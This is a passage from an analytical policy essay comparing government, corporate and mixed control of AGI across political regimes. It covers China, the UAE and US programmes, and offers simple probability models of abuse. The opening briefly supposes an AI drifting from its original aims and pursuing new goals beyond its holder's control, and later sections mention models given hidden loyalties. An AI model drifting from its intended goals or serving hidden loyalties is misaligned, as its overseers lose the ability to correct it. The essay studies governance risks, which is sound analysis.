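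Faults in the AI could end a person's control without returning power to anyone else. An AI that drifted from its original aims might pursue new ones just as effectively. The person would know about this risk, and so would have a reason to hesitate before permanently handing decisions to the AI.

A government or company could instead agree to an end date before AGI exists. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, in which William MacAskill prefers a consortium of democracies, proposes that the consortium run the project under a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after a set number of years. The satellite organisation Intelsat did this, starting under interim agreements in 1964 and replacing them with permanent ones in 1973. But no member of Intelsat could use its satellites to overpower the others. Whoever controls an AGI project could agree to the same terms and then refuse to renegotiate,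 unless the other members had a way to enforce the deadline, such as their own copies of the weights and the computers to run them.

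## How the answer changes with the political regime

Many checks on governments and companies exist only in some countries. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win part of its case, but a Chinese developer in the same position would have no independent court to turn to. A private AI company with a powerful founder can therefore be fairly safe in one country and very dangerous in another.

### How researchers classify regimes

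The most detailed public data on political regimes come from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which relies on ratings by thousands of scholars. Its main index runs from 0 to 1. It combines a score for elections (E), which also covers free speech and the freedom to form parties, with a score for checks on the executive (C), which covers the legislature, the courts and civil liberties:

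index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

A country with perfect elections but no checks on the winners would score only 0.25, as would a country with perfect checks but no elections.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use V-Dem's data to sort countries into four types.

| Type | Main features | Countries in 2025 | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
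| Liberal democracy | Free elections, and courts and a legislature that restrain the executive | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, but weaker restraints | 56 | 19% | United States, Brazil |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall well short of free and fair | 57 | 46% | India, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, United Arab Emirates |

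V-Dem counts a country as autocratizing when small yearly falls in its election score add up to more than 0.1. By that rule 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy.

The four types don't separate rule by a party from rule by one person, or strong states from weak ones, and both distinctions matter a lot for AI. North Korea and Haiti are both closed autocracies, but North Korea's government controls nearly everything on its territory, while Haiti's has lost most of its capital to gangs.

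### How far American democracy has weakened

The United States scored 0.79 on V-Dem's index in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. It fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in a single year, and V-Dem stopped classing it as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Hungary took more than four years to fall as far, and India and Türkiye took about a decade. The score for Congress's power to restrain the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, and the courts' score dropped from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem's experts rate the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure reflects the 2024 election, which they considered free and fair.

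Some researchers distrust ratings of this kind. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at facts that need no expert judgement, such as how governing parties fare in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They considered whether the difference arose because experts had become too pessimistic or because leaders had switched to subtler methods that don't show up in election results. Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues defend V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, answering that any measure has to balance covering more of democracy against the risk of bias. This dispute began before 2025 and concerns the global trend, so it can't settle what happened in the United States that year.

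Other objections are about the American score itself. Williams, in *American Backsliding?*, traces V-Dem's pessimism mainly to its ratings of Congress, and points out that any such index depends on what its makers count as democracy. Liberty Nation's *experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, a partisan commentary, blames the score on the experts' politics. It also cites Freedom House, an American research group, whose rating of the US fell much more slowly, by 12 points over 20 years to 81 out of 100.

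There is less dispute about whether American democracy is declining than about how much. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) describes several separate measures that fell in 2025. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, called the United States "patient zero" of a global decline, according to Common Dreams' *Report Finds Global Deterioration in Democracy* (2026). The country is probably best described as a weakening democracy whose elections still work.

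### Five regimes compared

| Regime | If the government controls AGI | If a private company controls it | More dangerous holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracy | Voters, courts and legislators can restrain it | The government can restrain the company, and voters and courts restrain the government | The government, slightly |
| Weakening democracy | The executive has already escaped some of its checks | Courts may protect an owner who refuses, but the owner may prefer an alliance | The government, unless the owner is its ally |
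| One-party state | Only rivals in the party and foreign powers can restrain it | The party can overrule the owner | The government, slightly |
| Personal dictatorship | Only a coup, a revolt or a foreign power can stop it | The owner obeys, leaves or loses the company | No real difference |
| Weak state | The government might use AI to build a dictatorship, or lose the AI to rebels | Nobody in the country can restrain the company | The company, unless its home government restrains it |

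In a strong democracy such as Norway, company control of AGI is a little safer than government control, provided that officials know what the company is doing. The company would face a far more powerful government, which would itself face voters and judges. Norway's government does own extremely valuable assets without abusing them, including two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and a fund worth about $2 trillion that publishes its investments. But AGI might help ministers defy a court in a way that oil money doesn't.

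In a weakening democracy, checks on power fail at different speeds. A government AGI project would mostly answer to whichever institutions the executive had not yet bypassed. If a private company controlled the project, the executive would first have to persuade or force the owner to cooperate. That would take time and might attract attention, although some owners would be glad to help.

In a one-party state, the ruling party faces no real elections and appoints the judges, so the main restraint on its leader comes from other senior members. If a private company runs the AGI effort, its owner and staff have aims of their own, but none of them can overrule the party.

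Under a personal dictatorship, senior officials offer little restraint because the ruler can dismiss them. Pavel Durov, the founder of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, says that in December 2013 the security service demanded personal data on people organising protests in Ukraine, and that he refused. Within months he had sold his shares, lost his job and left Russia. A company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, soon owned all of VKontakte. Durov's refusal delayed the state and warned users, but it did not protect them for long.

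A weak state can't enforce its laws on much of its territory. It is unlikely to host a leading AGI effort, but a foreign company could bring its AI there. The closest precedent is the British East India Company, whose private army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. From 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it kept collecting them through a famine that killed a large part of the population. Only the British Parliament could restrain the company, and it first regulated the company's rule in 1773 and ended it in 1858. If the government of a weak state obtained AGI instead, it would gain the officials and soldiers it had lacked, and it might bring order or become a dictatorship.

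### How Beijing steers private AI companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up their relationship with the state with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state has several ways to influence these companies.

The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a branch in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires businesses to support it. The party reported in 2017 that 73 percent of private companies had a party organisation. These branches usually have no formal vote on business decisions, but they keep the party informed and pass on its wishes.

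State investors also buy shares in private companies. In 2021, a group that included a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Most of the money in the funds that finance young technology companies now comes from the state. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021.

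DeepSeek has gradually let in state investors. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding, including around 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that this was meant to keep him in charge. In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion. State investors such as China Mobile and China Life supplied 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in June, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If DeepSeek was worth at least as much in October as in June, the state investors ended up with no more than about 6 percent of the company.

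State shareholdings therefore give Beijing few votes at DeepSeek. Licensing matters more, because since August 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A 2024 standard calls for testing each model on at least 500 questions it should refuse to answer and at least 500 it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

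Officials also have leverage over developers through computing power. Yu describes how the government plans power stations together with data centres and has built computing hubs in the poorer western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Purchasing rules guarantee demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, and officials informally tell state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. A developer that depends on those data centres or hopes to sell to state bodies has good reason to avoid a quarrel with the government.

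### What happened to Jack Ma

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps. Its founder, Jack Ma, controlled just over half of its votes with less than a tenth of the economic interest, much as founders with extra votes do at some American companies. In October 2020, Ant was about to raise roughly $34 billion in the largest stock market listing in history.

In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Officials then made Ant restructure so that they could supervise it more like a bank. They also fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market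 power. In January 2023, Ant announced changes that cut Ma's share of the votes from about 53 to about 6 percent.

The regulators had good reasons to act. Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne nearly all the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Regulators elsewhere might have objected too. But officials had approved the listing before the speech and stopped it ten days after, and Ma's majority of the votes did not protect him.

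In 2026 Chinese regulators used similar power over an AI company when they blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, which has Chinese founders and makes AI agents. By October Manus had raised $500 million on its own, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

### Why Beijing leaves its companies some freedom

The campaign against technology companies cost China money as well as Ma. Alibaba's American shares lost about four-fifths of their value in the two years after Ma's speech, partly for other reasons, and private investment in young companies fell. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping invited business leaders to a meeting in Beijing. Ma attended, and so did Liang, whose company's cheap and capable model had just surprised the world. Alibaba now builds some of the best open-weight models.

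The Cairo Review describes a paradox of control in which Beijing can compel its AI companies more easily than Washington can, but compulsion doesn't produce leading models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, and that the company delayed a new model after failing to train it on them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

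However, this freedom is least secure when AI matters most. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if, for example, a company becomes indispensable while resisting guidance on military or security uses, or an American breakthrough leaves China dependent on firms whose incentives differ from the state's. A Chinese company close to building AGI could meet both conditions.

In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and AI agents, that would give the state more control over AI companies without giving it ownership. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies would face closer oversight when they transferred the technology itself or ran it on servers abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The draft exempts technology that companies have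 already made public (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have since registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

China's economic planning agency also promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such a law could reduce accidents and restrain companies, but it would do little to restrain the party, which controls the legislature, the regulators and the courts.

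### Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI

Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates, has much less need to steer private owners because its ruling family already runs most of its AI industry. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both G42, the main AI company, and MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the state fund Mubadala set up in 2024. A government research body, the Technology Innovation Institute, trains the Falcon family of open-weight models.

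In the United Arab Emirates, the person who oversees national security also oversees G42, the company that could supply AI for that work. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. Reporters traced links between the app and G42. ToTok's founders denied that it was used for spying, and no Emirati court or legislature publicly investigated the allegation.

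The strongest restraint on Abu Dhabi is its need for American chips. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. The US government can also refuse export licences, but it uses that power mainly to keep technology away from China, which does little to protect residents of the Emirates whom the state might monitor.

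The Emirates also have influence in the United States. The Emirati investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati president's brother, had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million just before the 2025 inauguration. A few months later, the Trump administration agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced chips. No public evidence shows that the two deals were connected, but a foreign government is a less reliable check when its leader's family does business with the ruler it is supposed to restrain.

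### Is a private company in an autocracy really private?

Many American officials treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, called the release of open weights a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. The report also has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyber force. In June, The Cairo Review had found no evidence that Chinese laboratories were deeply involved in military work, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. But the US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military to modernise. Chinese companies therefore probably differ in how closely they work with the military.

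The claim that private control amounts to state control is close to true when an owner and the state openly disagree. Ma lost voting control and Durov left his country. The claim is much less accurate between disputes. Liang apparently decides what DeepSeek researches and trains, and he told investors that the company is interested only in making its models more intelligent. But the state has the last word on release and can restrict access to computing power.

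That remaining freedom has some value as a check, because a state laboratory could choose its staff for loyalty, making them less likely than a private company's employees to refuse or expose an abusive order. Beijing also can't recall published weights, which may be one reason it now wants companies to register before they release models. But Beijing tolerates independent founders largely because it needs their researchers, and it would need those researchers much less once AI could do their work.

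### Does private ownership protect a weakening democracy?

The best argument for private control in a weakening democracy is that the courts often remain effective longer than the legislature. Congress would have to supervise a government AGI project, and V-Dem's score for Congress fell about four times as far as its score for the courts in 2025. A private company can go to court without help from Congress, as Anthropic did.

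American law firms had a similar experience in 2025, when President Trump issued orders punishing firms that had represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and Nord and colleagues note that four federal judges ruled against the orders. But nine other firms made deals with the administration instead, promising nearly $1 billion in free legal work.

Some owners go further and become allies of the government. In Hungary, businessmen friendly to the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, bought up newspapers and broadcasters, and in 2018 they gave more than 400 outlets to a single pro-government foundation. Private ownership made it easier for Orbán to control the press, because his allies could buy it and he didn't need to censor or nationalize it. Voters still removed him in April 2026.

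Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most leading models, provided another example in November 2026. It faced questions about how $10 billion of its restricted chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Its board unanimously dismissed chief executive Jensen Huang and ruled out his return, then unanimously reinstated him 11 days later. According to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should come back.

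Chinese officials stripped a founder of control, while the American president helped reinstate an executive whose board had removed him. An executive who owes his job to the president has less reason to refuse the president a favour. If this happened at a company with a leading model, the board would no longer be a check on the chief executive, and the chief executive would no longer be a check on the president.

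Competition between companies, which protects customers, makes such an alliance easier to find. If each company independently has a chance p of agreeing to an abusive request, the chance that at least one of n companies agrees is:

chance of finding a partner = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a president has a 40 percent chance of getting any one company to comply. If there are three equally good developers instead of a single leading one, the chance that at least one complies rises to 78 percent, assuming they decide independently. Their decisions aren't really independent, because punishing one company frightens the rest. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic had rejected.

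A president with a government laboratory would not have to ask a company for help, so even three private companies are some obstacle. A president's alliance with a company's owner can also break down, as Trump's with Elon Musk did in June 2025, and a president who had obtained the model's weights might drop the owner. One company's refusal does more to expose an abuse than to prevent it. Americans learned what the Pentagon wanted from Claude because Anthropic refused publicly. Exposure helps only while voters and judges can still act on it, so private ownership gives the most protection early in a democracy's decline and much less near the end.

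## Arrangements that mix state and company control

A president who wants a private AI company's help has to persuade or force the company to cooperate. Some people would like to write that obstacle into law or the company's charter, so that neither the state nor the company could use AGI dangerously alone. Other plans would tie the two so closely together that the obstacle would disappear. Whether a mixed arrangement raises or lowers the risk depends mostly on whether both parties must agree to an action or either can take it alone.

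### What joint consent does to the odds

Under joint consent, an important action needs the agreement of both the state and the company. Suppose each would abuse control of AGI with a probability of 0.1, and each decides independently. The chance of abuse is then:

- 0.1 if only one of them has control
- 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if both have to agree
- 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 if either can act alone

In this example, requiring both the state and the company to consent is a tenth as dangerous as giving control to only one of them, while letting either act alone is nearly twice as dangerous.

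Real states and companies do not decide independently. A state can threaten a company or offer it contracts, and a company can donate to politicians or make itself indispensable to the army. In this example, there is a 9 percent chance that the state wants the abuse and the company doesn't, and a 9 percent chance of the reverse. Let s be the chance that a willing state wins over a reluctant company, and c the chance that a willing company wins over a reluctant state. Then:

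chance of abuse under joint consent = 0.01 + 0.09s + 0.09c

| State wins over a reluctant company | Company wins over a reluctant state | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1% |
| Half the time | Never | 5.5% |
| Always | Never | 10% |
| Half the time | Half the time | 10% |
| Always | Always | 19% |

If the state can always get the company's consent, requiring that consent adds no protection, and the chance returns to 10 percent. If each can always get the other's consent, requiring both to agree is no safer than letting either act alone.

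Nobody knows the values of s and c. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic rejected. If s were likewise three in four, joint consent would cut the chance of abuse only from 10 to about 8 percent. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the companies were not being ordered to commit an obvious abuse.

A close partnership can also weaken the checks outside it. Suppose a single holder has a 10 percent chance of attempting an abuse, and courts, journalists and rivals fail to stop 30 percent of attempts. The chance of a successful abuse is then 3 percent. If the state and the company share control and each can persuade the other to go along half the time, the chance of an attempt is still 10 percent. But the state has less reason to investigate its partner, and the company has less reason to expose the state. If outside checks therefore fail 60 percent of the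 time, the chance of a successful abuse doubles to 6 percent.

Joint consent blocks good actions too. If each party independently approves a useful release 90 percent of the time, both approve it only 81 percent of the time. The loss is more serious in an emergency, such as a model attacking outside computers. If each party has an independent 80 percent chance of promptly ordering a shutdown, the chance of a prompt shutdown is 64 percent when both must agree and 96 percent when either can order it.

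A better rule would therefore require both parties to agree before a dangerous action starts, and let either one stop it. But stopping a service can also be an abuse. Elon Musk's reported order to cut Starlink coverage during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive would be an example, if he gave it. A party that could stop a model whenever it liked could also demand favours in return for letting it restart. One remedy would be for a stop to expire after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

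### Early access to new models

In June 2026, a voluntary American programme became something close to joint consent over the release of new models. President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back. The government would get up to 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in the draft.

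The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have required one without authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke.

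As written, the order lets the government see new models but not veto them. But export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman called "bad news". OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of export controls made the programme voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group with very different politics, had already reached the same conclusion in June.

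The government soon gained a say in early access as well. By July, officials reportedly had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which distributes Mythos, and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

A company that has to satisfy officials before a launch is less able to release a model recklessly, but the main danger here is the use of unreleased models. Under the programme, the company can still use its model in-house without launching it, while the government gets up to a month with a model that the public and most of the state's critics do not have.

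A month matters more when AI progresses faster. At the pace the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, the length of hacking tasks that AI can handle grows by about 20% in 30 days. If it doubled every two weeks, it would more than quadruple in that time.

Some of the programme's rules could reduce the danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30 days the framework would limit employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several parts of the administration would share the review, making it harder for one official to misuse the model secretly. However, the log would restrain a president only if someone outside the executive branch could read it.

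The White House reviewed the framework with selected companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

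This secrecy may protect the largest companies from competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that the preview mostly left out open-source developers. Nolan (2026) describes critics' worry that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The framework exempts open models, so it doesn't stop companies from publishing weights. But a closed developer trying to catch up has to prepare for rules it hasn't read, although its larger rivals have.

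The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse this arrangement. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center does not claim that either has happened. It wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that officials disclose the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. Under such a law, officials could still stop a release quickly, but it would be harder for them to do so for political purposes.

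At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also lists oversight by company boards. The agreement is voluntary and gives the government no veto. Good auditors might still help the public if they can publish their findings.

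### Golden shares and government stakes

A golden share gives its owner a veto over particular company decisions, usually without a share of the profits. Britain created many when it sold state companies in the 1980s, and still uses one to guard the engine maker Rolls-Royce against foreign control.

The United States government got a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. The president also appoints one of its directors. The company's charter gives the power of consent to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

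The government used its golden share within three months. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to The Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, and the company changed its mind.

An AI company's golden share could cover the sale of the company, the transfer of model weights, or changes to the rules its models follow. It would make some abuses harder, since a chief executive would need outside approval to change whom a model is loyal to. But it would not stop a president from asking the company for help with an abuse. He could offer consent to a merger or a new data centre in return, which would make him harder to refuse. In the formula above, a golden share lowers c, because officials can veto what the company wants, and raises s, because they can use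 the veto as a threat.

The government's stake in Intel, the chipmaker, has almost the opposite terms. In August 2025, two weeks after calling for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Trump announced that the government would take 9.9 percent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using money Intel was already due to receive from federal programmes, and got the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories.

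The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote its 9.9 percent stake with the board on nearly everything, which protects the directors from other shareholders. Investors who want to replace the board need half of all votes, so they have to win about 55 percent of the votes the government doesn't hold.

By June 2026, the government had some form of ownership interest in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The companies include Intel, IBM and the rare-earths producer MP Materials.

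### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to make Americans partners "in this revolution". Sam Altman had been privately suggesting something similar to officials for months. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was proposing that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes the aim as easing political pressure over the risks of OpenAI's models and over who should share in the profits.

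Other companies did not appear to have joined in. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported a few days later that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake. The idea was still under consideration in mid-July, when a Council on Foreign Relations podcast discussed *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something ten times larger. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest AI firms. A public fund would hold the shares and give ordinary Americans voting rights, representation on company boards and dividends.

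A stake of 5 percent would give the government very little control. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, the founders have a share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. If the other shares carry one vote each, owning 5 percent of them would give the government about 2.5 percent of the votes. Even owning half of them would give it only about 25 percent, unless the law overrode the founders' share.

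A small government stake in a company would add little to the government's financial incentive to go easy on that company, though critics of such stakes often worry about favoritism. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. Owning 5 percent of the shares would raise its interest in each dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25. Owning 50 percent would raise it to about 60 cents, and a regulator who delayed a profitable model would then cost the government far more.

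The political part of the worry applies to small stakes too. Officials can claim credit for a rising share price, and voters who expect dividends from the fund may resent restrictions on the companies it holds shares in. If a company offers shares partly to ease political pressure, as Wang describes, it probably expects friendlier treatment in return.

The Sanders fund could come much closer to joint consent. A shareholder with exactly half of a company's votes can block anything that needs a majority, but can't pass anything alone. If citizens chose how the fund voted, they would be a third party, separate from the president and the founders. If the president appointed the fund's managers, the fund would mainly give the executive a second way to influence the company. In either case, the fund would have no vote on decisions that never go to shareholders, such as what to train and who may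 use it.

### The argument over full public ownership

The best-known forecast of a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no start-up could protect model weights from Chinese spies, and that because AGI could decide wars, it belonged under a military chain of command, subject to checks by the courts and Congress. He expected the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with defence contractors such as Boeing, rather than seize the companies outright.

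The events of 2026 partly fit this forecast. Officials took control of some releases, but they did not take over research or move it to secure government sites. Aschenbrenner's argument about theft is stronger than his argument about control. Governments have more experience protecting secrets than start-ups do, although their own staff have leaked some. But he would rely on Congress to restrain the project, and by V-Dem's ratings, Congress lost a lot of its power to restrain the president in 2025.

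In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders make an economic rather than a security case for nationalization. They argue that training costs are very high, that each model loses its value within months and that Chinese competitors give similar models away. They think the government should take over both companies if investors give up on them. Researchers would work in something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, and regulated utilities would run the data centres, as they now supply water and electricity. The public would get open models that did not serve advertisers.

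The essay's plan depends on the companies failing, and Anthropic at least did not look close to failing. Lichtenberg reports that its revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May. The plan also addresses a different problem from the abuse of a decisive lead. If similar models are available free from China a few months later, no single holder has such a lead, and the danger of abuse is relatively small. The essay proposes civil-service pay for researchers and accepts that some would leave. A government project would then lose talent, including some of the people best placed to refuse an order.

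Opponents of nationalization mostly fear that it would make the state and the companies indistinguishable. Sacks wrote that it would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style social credit system. In the formula's terms, he expects fusion to destroy the independence that makes a second party useful. His argument also applies to looser ties, including government stakes, and he has opposed some of those ties too. In June, he warned against restricting access to the newest models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

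Free-market analysts also worry about innovation. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking officials, and that companies close to government use permission requirements to keep out newcomers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, takes a similar view. The secret framework of 2026 is some evidence for their point about newcomers. But the argument is weakest where a mistake could be irreversible, because trial and error depends on correcting mistakes, and people might not be able to undo a seizure of power.

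Some people in the industry think the argument is already moving towards public ownership. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months warning other technology leaders "we're going to be nationalized". He blamed companies that boasted of replacing workers with AI.

### Laboratories that the state owns and contractors run

The United States already mixes state and contractor control at its national laboratories. The Department of Energy owns 17, and contractors run 16 of them. The government owns the site, the equipment and the weapon designs, while a university or company hires the staff and manages the work for a fee. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 2006.

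This arrangement would solve some of the problems with Schneier and Sanders's plan. A contractor can pay researchers more than the civil service does. Under Energy Department rules, the public can also obtain records held by the contractor through the Freedom of Information Act if the contract makes them government property, subject to the usual exemptions.

The contractor has little power to block the government, however. It can give up the contract, but the government keeps the laboratory and can hire someone else. After a series of management scandals, the Energy Department announced in 2003 that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition for the first time, and a new company that included the university took over in 2006. If a contractor running an AGI laboratory refused an abusive order, the refusal would cause a delay only until the government found a replacement.

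Congress could give an AGI laboratory a power that the nuclear weapons laboratories already have. Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories must state in writing whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether any needs an underground test. The secretaries of energy and defence may add comments but must pass the reports to the president unchanged, and the president must send them to Congress. An AGI laboratory's director could be required to report in the same way on which instructions the models follow, who has used them without safeguards and whether anyone has asked for a hidden loyalty. The president could still replace the director through the contractor, but doing so just before a report was due would attract attention.

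### Bostrom's open global investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed almost the reverse of nationalization, a model he calls open global investment. One or more companies would build AGI and sell shares to people and governments all over the world, including rivals of the United States. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize them or force foreign shareholders to sell. To strengthen that promise, the companies could spread their data centres across several countries, which could seize the centres if the host government broke it.

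Bostrom gives three main reasons for the arrangement. Property law is old and tested, while a new institution for AGI would not be. Powerful people and governments that owned shares would have a reason to defend the arrangement. The arrangement could also start soon, because today's companies already resemble it.

He also argues that it would spread AGI's benefits more evenly than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If American citizens, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For global share ownership it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and most people in the world own no shares, so they would have no direct say under either system.

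Sharing votes widely is a bigger problem than sharing profits. In Bostrom's example, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. He suggests that the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties, though ideally votes would be spread widely. If one person held all the 1,000-vote shares and every other share had one vote, that person would need only about 0.1 percent of the equity for a majority. The leading companies' founders already have extra votes, so foreign investors can buy a share of the profits much more easily than a share of the control.

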